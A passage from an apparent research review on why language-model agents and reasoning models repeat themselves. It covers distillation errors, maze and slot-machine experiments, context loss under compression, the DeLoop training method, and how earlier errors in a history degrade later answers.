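Every model looped at temperature 0, and looping became rarer as the temperature rose. Within a family, larger models looped less. Most models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest third of the problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest third. The two Phi-4 models looped more on easier problems, apparently because they often found the answer and then endlessly repeated a sentence about presenting it.

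These rates depend heavily on how a loop is defined. If a 10-gram only has to appear ten times, QwQ's rate rises from 4% to 49%. Pipis and colleagues read responses that only this looser rule flagged and found that nearly all were harmless, such as a solution that reused one formula.

The OpenThinker3 models are distilled, which means they learned from text written by a larger teacher model, QwQ. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher. The smaller student loops in 30% of its responses and the teacher in 4%, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops. But the gap could also arise if a small student has a stronger tendency to copy its own text.

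### A hard step next to an easy one

Pipis and colleagues describe two ways in which such errors cause loops. They call the first risk aversion. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and restates a known fact with probability 0.3. The right step is one of five candidates, and the student can't tell which. Its average training loss is then

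−0.3 log q₀ − (0.7/5)(log q₁ + … + log q₅),

where q₀ is the probability that it restates the fact and q₁ to q₅ are the probabilities of the five candidates. The loss is lowest at q₀ = 0.3, with 0.14 for each candidate.

The student still moves on with a total probability of 0.7, as the teacher does. But greedy decoding picks the single most probable option, which is now the restatement. This leaves the student where it was, so it restates the fact again. The teacher would move on under the same decoding rule. In general, if the easy step has probability p and there are n indistinguishable candidates, greedy decoding picks the easy step whenever p is greater than (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3, three candidates are enough.

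OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on a problem about sorting twelve letters into pairs. It counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating that the letters in each pair are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the response off just before its final loop and had the student and the teacher each continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, used as the judge, marked 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's as containing a useful insight.

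### A maze with known probabilities

In real reasoning, nobody knows the correct probability of each step, so Pipis and colleagues trained a model with 85 million parameters on small mazes. A start point leads to a junction, where five paths branch off to five dead ends, one of which is the goal. The model reads a list of connections and has to write a route. The training routes move towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each point and jump back to the start with probability 0.3.

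The only hard step is at the junction, where the model has to identify the path that leads to the goal. Everywhere else there is one way forward. Under greedy decoding, the model often went back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.5% of mazes, compared with the 20% it would have reached by picking a path at random.

With shorter paths, the same twelve-layer model learned to choose correctly and never looped. Smaller models trained on short paths still looped from the junction back to the start, about 10 times per maze with two layers and about 53 times with one. A step can therefore be hard because training fails to find the solution or because the model is too small.

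These loops did not depend on self-reinforcement. In a variant whose training routes sometimes tried wrong paths, the probability of jumping back stayed near 0.3 no matter how often the model had already jumped back. It rose towards 1 only when Pipis and colleagues made one in every 1,000 training routes an endless loop.

### Errors that return with the same decision

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In a second kind of maze, the training routes follow one of the five paths, chosen with equal probability, to its end and return to the start if the goal is not there. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly uneven, and a path that was more likely than the others on one visit to the junction tended to be more likely on the next. Under greedy decoding, the model took its most-used path about 12 times on average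 and reached the goal in 44% of mazes.

The second-ranked path was also the same on 60% of consecutive visits, compared with about 20% for a random ranking. Copying could explain why the model repeats its first choice, since its earlier choice is in its context. But it does not easily explain why the second-ranked path stays the same, because greedy decoding never acts on that option.

OpenThinker3-1.5B showed a similar pattern on a problem about numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, then made the same mistake several more times.

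A third maze combines the two mechanisms and may explain why an agent would retry something it has just seen fail. Of the ten paths, the training routes take the right one with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. At first, the student cannot tell the paths apart. Once it has tried a wrong path, it can recognise it from the history as one of the wrong ones the teacher sometimes takes, so it gives that path a probability of 0.125. The nine unknown paths share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each. The failed path is now the most probable, so greedy decoding takes it again. Pipis and colleagues offer this calculation only as a possible explanation for the repetition in their trained model, which took its most-used path about 17 times on average.

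An agent with one failed query and dozens of untried ones could be in the same position. Here the history contributes to the repetition because it shows which option failed, not because it provides text to copy.

Changing the training data can remove such loops. In the second maze, Pipis and colleagues made the training routes slightly less likely to re-enter a path already tried. The model then found the goal in every maze under greedy decoding and never repeated a path.

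### What temperature repairs

Developers of reasoning models usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to prevent loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). To see how much this can help in the first maze, suppose that at temperature 1 a student always gives the jump back a probability of 0.3 and each of the five paths 0.14. The temperature formula then gives its probabilities at other temperatures.

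| Temperature | Jumps back | Takes the right path | Average visits to the junction before it takes any path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 10 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | never takes one |

A higher temperature makes the student leave the junction sooner. But the student is still equally likely to take any of the five paths, so only one departure in five is correct at any temperature above 0. The trained model's success rate also rose to only about 20%.

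When the training routes included some wrong paths, which taught the model to recover from them, it reached the goal in 72% of mazes at temperature 1, but its routes averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. In the second maze, where the model's errors were small, any of the higher temperatures raised success to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the routes were no longer than a perfect learner's. Raising the temperature therefore works well when errors are small, but only hides their effect when they are large. The OpenThinker3 models resemble the large-error case, since at high temperatures they rarely loop but still write much longer responses than their teacher.

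Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured how models escape from a loop that has already begun, using GPT-2 and Pythia. Let Δ be the difference in raw score between the repeated token and its best competitor. At temperature T, the competitor is exp(−Δ/T) times as probable as the repeated token. A model that writes N more tokens has roughly N chances to escape, so escape becomes likely once N exp(−Δ/T) reaches about 1, which gives

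T ≈ Δ / ln N.

With Δ = 5, a model needs a temperature of about 1.1 to escape a loop within 100 tokens, but only about 0.5 within 10,000. In Farid's measurements, Δ grew as a loop continued and then levelled off, and larger models needed higher temperatures to escape.

Farid also tested three automatic controls on GPT-2. One raised the temperature when a loop began, one deleted the text back to the start of the loop, and one adjusted the temperature continuously. All three removed exact loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid's explanation is that the loop is stored in the context, while the controls act on the randomness. This doesn't fully explain why deleting the text did no better, since that removes the loop from the context. A preference in the policy would explain both this result and the failure of Gumaan's clean retries.

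A higher temperature may vary the wording of an agent's actions without changing which action it chooses. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers left a file containing the solution in the terminal environment where agents worked. Temperature had almost no effect on whether an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b investigated the file.

### Narrow choices at the slot machine

Simulated slot machines provide evidence from tasks with feedback. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues tested the Gemma2 models on machines whose coloured buttons gave different average rewards. The model made 50 choices per episode and could see all its earlier choices and rewards. A good player tries every button and then mostly chooses the one with the highest average reward.

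With ten buttons and a short chain of thought before each choice, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40% of the buttons on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65%. Without a chain of thought, all three tried about 25%. The models mostly stopped exploring after ten steps, and they did not resume when Schmied and colleagues extended episodes to 100 steps. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 70 billion parameters also stopped exploring early.

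Schmied and colleagues call this greediness, because the models stay with the best button among the few they have tried. It is not the same as greedy decoding. The agents still respond to rewards, but from early in the episode they use a needlessly small set of actions.

Ignorance of the right method does not explain the behaviour. Schmied and colleagues instructed the 27-billion-parameter model to use a standard algorithm called UCB, which scores each button as

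average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of steps so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. An untried button has n = 0 and an infinite score, so it should come first. The model identified the best-scoring button correctly in almost 90% of steps. But in 64% of those steps it pressed the best button it had already tried, and in only 24% did it press the one that its own calculation favoured. In one response, it gave the untried buttons infinite scores and then pressed green, which it had already pressed seven times. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing–doing gap.

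Training reduced these problems but did not remove them. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the models for reasoning that led to high payouts. This raised the share of buttons the smallest model tried by 12 percentage points. An additional reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share from about 50% to 70%. Forcing the models to press every button once at the start also worked well. The largest model then played almost as well as the algorithm, so it could choose well once it had the information but did not collect enough of it by itself.

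Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested whether models prefer an option before they have any history. They had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose between planets X and Y 100 times in each run, with 200 runs per setting. Each planet paid out 25% of the time. The models could answer with only one token, so they could not write out any reasoning first. Their first choice was almost always X, a preference that can only come from the policy and the prompt.

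That preference did not determine how the runs ended. At temperature 0, each model chose one planet at least 80% of the time in at least 90% of its runs, but that planet was often Y. At temperature 1, DeepSeek's choices averaged out to an even split between X and Y. The models therefore started with a weak preference for X and a much stronger tendency to repeat their last choice. At temperature 0, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of their losses. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) found the same early commitment in agents choosing repeatedly between two partners for a task, and many runs settled on the worse partner.

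Raising the temperature mostly didn't reduce this rigidity. The exception was Gemini at temperature 2.0, in a version where one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. The added randomness made Gemini switch after half of its losses, but it didn't explore more sensibly, since its share of choices for the better planet fell from 98% to 65%.

### Why the trouble would come late

A fixed policy can produce a late failure if the hard part of the task comes late. Suppose a coding agent has twelve failing tests to repair. For ten of them the cause is obvious, and the policy assigns probability 0.7 to the right repair and 0.3 to rerunning the tests. The other two have five plausible causes each, so the 0.7 is split evenly among five repairs, and rerunning the tests, still at 0.3, is more likely than any one of them at 0.14. With greedy decoding, the agent repairs the ten easy tests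 without a mistake and then reruns the test suite until the episode ends.

Agents tend to do easy work first because their policy assigns those actions the highest probability. The remaining work is harder, so the chance of getting stuck at each step rises even though the policy has not changed. Zhao raised the same possibility about METR's data. The results on hard and easy problems support the argument indirectly, but Pipis and colleagues did not measure when loops usually begin.

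An experimenter could test this view by giving a fresh agent the project with the ten easy repairs already made and no record of how they were made. The fresh agent should get stuck on the remaining two tests as often as the original if the policy causes the loop, and less often if the accumulated history does. If the policy is the cause, putting the two hard tests first should also make the loop appear at the beginning.

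Vending-Bench fits this account fairly well, since the breakdowns usually began when expected goods were missing and the normal routine stopped working. BioBlue fits less well, because its agents faced the same simple decision at every step. Managing two levels may be harder than managing one, which could explain why only the two-level task produced runaways, but the task did not get harder at step 31 or step 67.

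### Preference or history?

Loops inside a chain of thought may also differ from loops of actions, because an agent receives results that should help it stop. But a result helps only if it gives the agent new information. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) describes an agent that tried to open a mechanical puzzle box. When a joint failed to move, the agent saw the same state again, much like a model rereading its own restatement. Trials with noisier observations had fewer loops, although this is only a correlation. Even with feedback, agents in *TIDE* (2026) often repeated failed actions. As in the mathematics problems, larger models within a family looped less.

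The smallest Gemma2 model's growing certainty about repeated actions, described earlier, fits copying better than a preference it had before the episode. When Schmied and colleagues repeated one button up to 100 times in the history, this model chose the most frequent button in 96% of cases, even though the history contained a better one. The largest model did so in 14%. The experimenters had picked the repeated button, so an earlier preference for it cannot explain the result. Reinforcement learning halved this frequency bias, from 70% to 35%, when the button had been repeated only a few times, but the bias remained strong after many repetitions.

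Agents built on diffusion language models, which fill in a whole passage over several rounds, show a similar bias. In *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026) examined 208 situations in a simulated household where an action had just failed. The diffusion model LLaDA consistently preferred the failed action to a sensible alternative, and changing the goal hardly affected this preference. Qiu and colleagues attribute it to the failed action being in the context.

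The two explanations disagree only about whether the agent would favour the repeated action without its history. The tendency to copy is also part of the policy, but counting it as a bias of this kind would remove the difference between the explanations.

Pipis and colleagues came close to testing this by having OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher continue the same unfinished responses five times each with greedy decoding.

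| Where the student's response was cut off | Student continues | Teacher continues |
|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs, just before the final loop | loops every time | never loops |
| Divisibility by 22, at the first contradiction | repeats the mistake, corrects it, then gets stuck later | corrects the mistake every time |
| Divisibility by 22, after several loops | loops every time | loops every time |

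In the first two rows, the same history leads to different results in different models, so the policy matters. In the last row, the teacher loops too, after a history that already contains many repetitions. The change could also come from the subproblem, since the models were by then listing combinations of digits. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning models usually repeat the same ideas before they repeat the exact text. A preference in the policy could make the model start repeating ideas, and copying could then make it repeat the same wording.

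A preference about the current state can't fully explain at least one BioBlue run. GPT-4o mini harvested 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in a fixed cycle while the stock stayed at 20. If its choice had depended only on the stock, it would have harvested the same amount each time or varied the amount at random. To keep the cycle in order, the agent had to use its record of earlier harvests.

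## Fourth view: the agent loses track of what it has done

According to the lost-track explanation, an agent sends the same useless query eight times because it acts each time as if the query were new. The harness may have cut the earlier attempts from the context, a long history may have buried them, or the model may read them without acting on them. This explanation doesn't require the agent to have a tendency to copy or a false belief. The query was worth trying once, and it still looks worth trying if the earlier attempts don't affect the choice.

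In transcripts of long episodes, agents often seem to lose track of what they have done. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures. In one, web agents that succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks fell below 10% when the same tasks were placed inside a longer history, although the information they needed was still in the context. They mostly lost sight of the objective and got stuck in loops. In another, coding agents in long conversations reread files they had already processed and repeated calls that had failed.

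### Accuracy in long contexts

Most research on long contexts measures accuracy rather than loops. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) adapts 15 tasks from an existing agent benchmark, keeping the instructions the same while increasing the amount of material to read. In one task, the agent collects exam dates from emails and a course website in a spreadsheet. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with 75 runs per cell.

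| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.7 | 38.7 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Adding courses here increases the number of exam dates to collect as well as the length. The main failure was too little exploration rather than repetition. Beyond about 96,000 tokens, most agents stopped increasing their tool calls although there was more to read. Agents repeated calls when the material no longer fitted in the context window. Claude Opus 4.5 accepts 200,000 tokens, and once the harness dropped the oldest text, the agent had to call its tools again to recover it.

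Models also lose accuracy on long inputs when not acting as agents. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. On average, overall scores for the full range were 24.3% lower than scores for inputs up to 128,000 tokens. The drop was 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for a version of GLM-4.7 that does not reason before answering. Scores fell most on retrieving passages and answering questions from documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports a median loss of 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

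The newest models have nearly solved simple retrieval. The programmer Simon Willison reports that on an OpenAI test that hides eight related items in a long text, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at up to a million. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and uses its own notes to improve its work.

But a model can find a record and still not use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put filler text between the description of a problem and the question about it. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. An agent might be able to quote its failed query on request and still send it again. *AgentLongBench* (2026) reports that agents struggle particularly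 to keep track of a state that changes over many steps, and that external memory does not reliably help.

### What compression removes

Compression can delete facts, but Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a subtler loss in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated applications in which an agent can look up any forgotten fact again. At 590 points where the harness had compressed the history, they restored the state of the applications and let the agent continue for up to five actions. Some continuations started from the recent history in full and others from the summary.

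With the summary, the agent's first action hit an error in about 11 more of every 100 continuations. Exact repeats of earlier calls rose by only about 3 per 100 at the first action, but by more from the second action on. The agent seems to have hit an error first and then redone old work to figure out where it was in the task.

Another test measured how often the agent stopped once its work was finished. With a limit of about 2,000 tokens, it stopped in 44.6% of samples after reading a summary, 66.6% after reading the full history, and 77.2% when the harness kept only the latest text. The exact text of the most recent actions was therefore a better sign that the task was over than a summary of everything. Min and colleagues think that a summary turns an ordered sequence of actions into a description of progress, which makes it harder for the agent to tell how far it has got. They could not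 separate this effect from that of omissions or errors in the summaries.

Most single compressions do little harm. In a follow-up, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 197 of them. For each one, they ran the rest of the task nine times with the summary and nine times without it. The summary lengthened the rest of the run in 151 cases, but by more than five steps in only 12. It cut the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points in 11 cases. Over whole runs, compression reduced the number of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts much more than the number they solved at least once. Agents that have to work out where they were in the task usually manage it, but not every time. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, compression also made success rates fall faster as tasks grew longer.

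### DeLoop's definition and loop rates

The most direct test of the lost-track explanation comes from *DeLoop*, which Chen, Singh and colleagues published in October 2026. They describe step t by the pair

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ),

where aₜ is the tool call, oₜ is the result, and κ removes differences in spacing and in the order of arguments. The step is a looping action if xₜ equals xᵢ for some earlier step i. A run loops if it contains at least one looping action, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop.

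One wasted repeat is therefore enough, and a loop rate of 50% does not mean that half the agents were stuck.

Their main environment, CodeGym, turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. In one run the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It asked for the next unvisited server three times and got the same position each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. Later it marked the server and moved on.

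The agent was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, run with greedy decoding. Once the history passed a set length, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and had the model summarise everything in between. The summary prompt included an instruction to preserve the actions the model had carried out and their results.

| History | Runs that loop |
|---|---|
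| Full | 29.0% |
| Compressed above 8,192 tokens | 51.0% |
| Compressed above 4,096 tokens | 57.3% |
| Compressed above 2,048 tokens | 64.7% |

Compression at 4,096 tokens also raised the share of actions that were looping from 6.6% to 24.8%. It had the same effect on larger models. On tasks long enough to trigger compression, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 33.1% of runs with the full history and 61.9% with summaries. These limits are tiny compared with the context windows of current models, and the Gemini agents compressed at only 1,400 tokens, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a deployed agent loops.

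Runs that looped failed more often in all six models for which Chen and colleagues compared the two groups.

| Model, with compression | Failure rate of looping runs | Failure rate of loop-free runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 12% |

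### Deleting the record of one action

Compression changes many things at once, so Chen and colleagues also removed a single item. They took 300 compressed histories from 253 tasks, each ending just before the agent's next decision. They made two versions of each history, one with the latest completed call and its result and one without them, and sampled the next action eight times from each version.

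The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record present and in 48.8% with the record deleted. The 300 points were fixed before any sampling, so they could not have been chosen to favour the result. This comparison is the best evidence for the lost-track explanation, because the two contexts differ only in whether the record is present.

The finding also conflicts with the simplest form of the copying explanation, in which a call in the context makes the same call more likely. Here, having a call and its result in the context made the model far less likely to repeat the call. As in Gumaan's free runs, the model had chosen these calls itself and would often have repeated them without a record of having made them.

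A further experiment shows which part of the record keeps the agent from repeating calls. Chen and colleagues took 150 points where the agent had looped and 80 where repeating a call was reasonable because its result had changed before. They rebuilt the history in several forms and measured how often the agent repeated the call.

| What the context contains | Repeats at looping points | Repeats at reasonable retries |
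|---|---|---|
| History before the call first ran | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| The same, with a note that the agent proposed the call but did not run it | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| The same note, with the result the call would return | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| History ending just after the call ran | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Full history up to the later decision | 16.5% | 51.7% |
| Full history without the record of the call | 53.3% | 64.8% |

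(In the first three rows the agent has not run the call yet, so choosing it is not really a repeat.)

At points where the agent was looping, stating the call's result made the agent choose that call much less often, while merely mentioning the call had no effect. The exact wording hardly matters, since a one-line statement of the action and its result worked almost as well as the original record in a similar test on other tasks. The agent's use of the record also depended on the situation, as it retried much more often where a retry made sense.

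Without the record, the agent returned to the same call about half the time. Losing the record therefore explains why nothing stopped the repetition, but not why the agent favoured that call over the others. That preference must come from the policy and the situation, as in the policy-bias explanation.

### Why the restraint might fade

The same table may explain why agents drift late in an episode. At looping points, the agent repeated the call in 4.9% of samples just after running it, and in 16.5% once more history had accumulated, although the full record of the call was still in that history. If every record influences the agent less as the history grows, an agent with a long history has many old actions that it no longer treats as done.

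One weakness of the comparison is that Chen and colleagues picked these points because the agent had looped there, so the repeat rate would be high even if records never lost their influence on the agent. The task had also progressed between the call and the decision, which may have given the agent other reasons to repeat the call. A cleaner test would insert irrelevant steps between the call and the decision and leave everything else unchanged.

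Looping became more common as episodes went on. The next table shows the share of steps that were looping actions at each stage, among runs that reached that stage.

| Steps | Full history | Compressed | Compressed, after DeLoop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 2.3% | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| 6–10 | 6.8% | 22.3% | 4.1% |
| 11–15 | 11.3% | 32.8% | 7.0% |
| 16–20 | 13.9% | 42.8% | 25.7% |

Chen and colleagues call this share the loop hazard, but it differs from the hazard defined earlier because it counts every looping action in a run, not just the first. Some of the rise would occur even if the agent did not change, because later steps have more earlier steps to match, agents that are already looping keep adding to the count, and easy tasks end early and drop out. The gap between the columns is more informative. It is small in the first five steps, when there is little to compress, and wide afterwards.

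### Training on the agent's own loops

Chen and colleagues turned the loops into training data. Whenever an agent loops and later gets out, they build a preference pair from that run. The rejected action y⁻ is the looping action, and the preferred action y⁺ is the first later action that differs from it and does not loop. Both actions share the context x that the agent saw just before it looped. In the server example, marking the server is preferred to asking for it again.

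The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))]),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant, here 0.05. The loss falls as the model comes to favour y⁺ over y⁻ more strongly than the original did. No one has to say whether the task succeeded, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B come from runs that failed.

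| Model, with compression | Loop rate before, after | Tasks solved before, after | Steps per task before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3%, 6.1% | 25.1%, 25.9% | 15.0, 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9%, 12.3% | 45.1%, 52.3% | 15.3, 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5%, 12.9% | 37.7%, 44.8% | 13.5, 8.8 |

The training works because the action pairs come from real loops. On a separate set of tasks, training on about a thousand of these pairs cut the loop rate from the untrained model's 66.1% to 9.4%, while training on random pairs of actions from the agent's runs left it at 69.5%.

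After training, the smallest model almost stopped looping but solved hardly any more tasks. This is partly because it sometimes escaped loops by submitting a final answer. It did so 24.0% of the time at points where the untrained agent had looped, compared with 3.6% before training. On 164 of the 300 test tasks, it answered within four steps on average. It solved 30.1% of its runs on those tasks, the same share as the untrained agent, which took more than four times as many steps, so training saved wasted steps without making the model better at the problems. Shorter runs also have fewer chances to loop, but that explains only part of the improvement, because the loop rate also fell from 69.1% to 29.2% among runs of 11 to 20 steps.

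The training taught the agent to consult its record, but it must also have weakened the agent's preference for the repeated call, because the agent repeated the call less often even when the record was deleted. In the similar test mentioned above, which also used points where the agent had looped, the trained model repeated the call in 15.0% of samples with the record deleted, down from 43.3%. With the record present, it repeated the call in 3.4% of samples, down from 15.3%.

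### Loop detectors and blockers

Most harnesses deal with loops from outside the model. OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, flags an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. Chen and colleagues tried several responses to such a flag, and two changes to decoding, on the compressed Qwen3-8B agent.

| Control | Runs that loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
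| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| End the run when the agent is stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% |
| Remind the agent that it is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% |
| Have the agent criticise its own work | 55.3% | 24.3% |
| Raise the temperature from 0 to 0.7 | 63.3% | 29.3% |
| Penalise repeated tokens | 65.7% | 29.0% |

The loop rate is hard for a detector to improve, because a run has already looped by the time the detector triggers. A detector could still shorten the loop, but the reminder barely reduced the number of steps per task, from 15.0 to 14.9.

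A blocker acts earlier, refusing any call the agent has already made and returning the old result with a warning. This cut loops among executed calls to 5.7%, about as low as training did. But the agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. Training lowered such proposals to 13.6%. The blocker also left the number of tasks solved almost unchanged. It is still useful against repeats with side effects, such as a second payment.

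The agent kept proposing calls it had already made, even when the blocker had just shown it the earlier result. If a missing record were the whole problem, supplying the record should have helped more.

### Loops with the record in plain view

The larger problem for the lost-track explanation is that agents loop even with their full history in context. Qwen3-8B did so in 29.0% of runs. Under compression, 25.2% of its runs repeated a call whose full text was still in the context, and another 32.1% looped only on calls that the harness had summarised. Missing records can therefore explain roughly the increase that compression causes, but not the loops that happen without it. Llama 3.1 8B showed no increase, looping in 44.0% of runs with the full history and 43.7% with compression.

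Better records did not reliably help either. When the summary included a list of every action the agent had tried, Qwen3-8B looped in 62.7% of runs, more than with an ordinary summary. Of five compression methods, a structured trace of past actions gave Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite its highest loop rate. The explanation could still hold if the agents had their records but didn't use them, as Du's models could recite a problem and still get it wrong. That may well be true, but it describes the failure without explaining it. An agent that ignores its record looks the same from outside as one whose tendency to copy, or whose preference for an action, outweighs the record.

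In some tasks, removing history even helps. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. As failed searches piled up, the agents tended to give up or guess, long before their context was full. With GLM-4.7 on one set of questions, this happened in 58.2% of runs, and prompting the agent to keep searching lowered the figure only to 57.8%. Summarising the history whenever it passed 32,000 tokens raised accuracy from 33.8% to 49.0% and tool calls from 27.7 to 62.8 per question. The summaries made the agent more persistent, which helps when there are many places left to search, but in CodeGym may just lead the agent to make the same call again.

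The link between loops and failure is also only a correlation. Hard tasks could cause both, since an agent that doesn't know what to do next is likely to repeat itself and likely to fail. Two results for Qwen3-8B suggest that this explains much of the correlation. Training removed nearly all of the model's loops but changed its success rate by no more than a point. At a higher temperature, it looped more but also solved more tasks, though that comparison comes from a single run of the 300 tasks. The larger Qwen models improved by about seven points after training, which suggests that loops do cause some failures on tasks the agent could otherwise have finished. But the training also taught those models which action to take instead, so the gains may not come entirely from having fewer loops.

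The simulations described earlier fit this explanation unevenly. The vending agents did lose old text, but their breakdowns did not consistently follow the context filling up. The BioBlue agents had lost nothing. One of them increased the amount it ate by 5 units nearly every time, so it must have been reading the previous amount from its record.

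## Does the length of the episode do the harm, or the content of the history?

As an episode goes on, the agent's history gets longer and records more of its actions, including its mistakes. These changes happen together, so just watching agents doesn't show which one does the harm. Researchers separate them by editing the history. They correct mistakes, add irrelevant text, falsify results or delete the record of an action, then measure what the agent does next. Both length and content matter, but the largest models tested this way cope well with a long history if it contains no errors.

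### What the explanations predict

The four explanations make different predictions about these edits.

| Edit to the history | Copying | Misread evidence | Policy bias | Lost track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the mistakes, keep the length | better | better | no change | no change |
| Add irrelevant text | little change | little change | little change | worse |
| Delete the record of an action | fewer repeats | fewer repeats | no change | more repeats |
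| Cut the history down to the current state | better | better | no change | better, if the state is complete |

If agents copy patterns from their history, a history with fewer mistakes gives them fewer bad patterns to continue. If they misread evidence, they will take a correct history as evidence of a careful author. If the policy is biased, the agent's choice depends on the current state of the task, so editing the history without changing that state should make no difference. If agents lose track, their behaviour depends on whether they can still find and use their records. Several of these effects could operate at once, and an edit would then show only which is strongest.

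### A running sum with edited answers

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives one word, adds its number to a running total and replies with the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31, "doubt" −64 and "cable" −32, the correct replies are 88, 57, −7 and −39.

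The experiment tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models almost always got the first turn right. Yet within 15 turns, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. The errors came from having to keep a running total while doing both.

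The scoring ignores inherited mistakes. If the model has written 60 instead of 57 and the next number is −64, −4 counts as correct. Accuracy still fell over the run.

To separate the effect of length from that of content, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format. They varied the share of wrong replies and measured accuracy at turn 100. All the histories had the same number of turns, so any difference in accuracy came from their content. The history without errors showed the effect of length alone.

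With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length did some harm. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, and adding more errors lowered it more. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors because its history contains errors that look like its own.

Larger models coped better with a long correct history, but size did not remove the effect of errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose. For these models, the harm came from errors in the history rather than from its length of 100 turns. However, 100 turns of this task make a short text by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about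 histories of 100,000 tokens.

The scoring counts a reply as wrong if the model corrects an earlier error by returning to the true total, so it could exaggerate self-conditioning. But the models can rarely have done this, because without written reasoning even the largest could not reliably add up more than six numbers in one turn.

With reasoning switched on, however, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier replies were all correct or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, or that the models may approach each turn afresh because the harness removes their reasoning from earlier turns. The models did not refer back to their earlier answers in their written reasoning.

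Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not prevent self-conditioning, which still occurred in Gemma3 models when their history contained artificial reasoning with mistakes. Asking the models to check their earlier totals helped at first, but the checks soon filled the context and accuracy collapsed.

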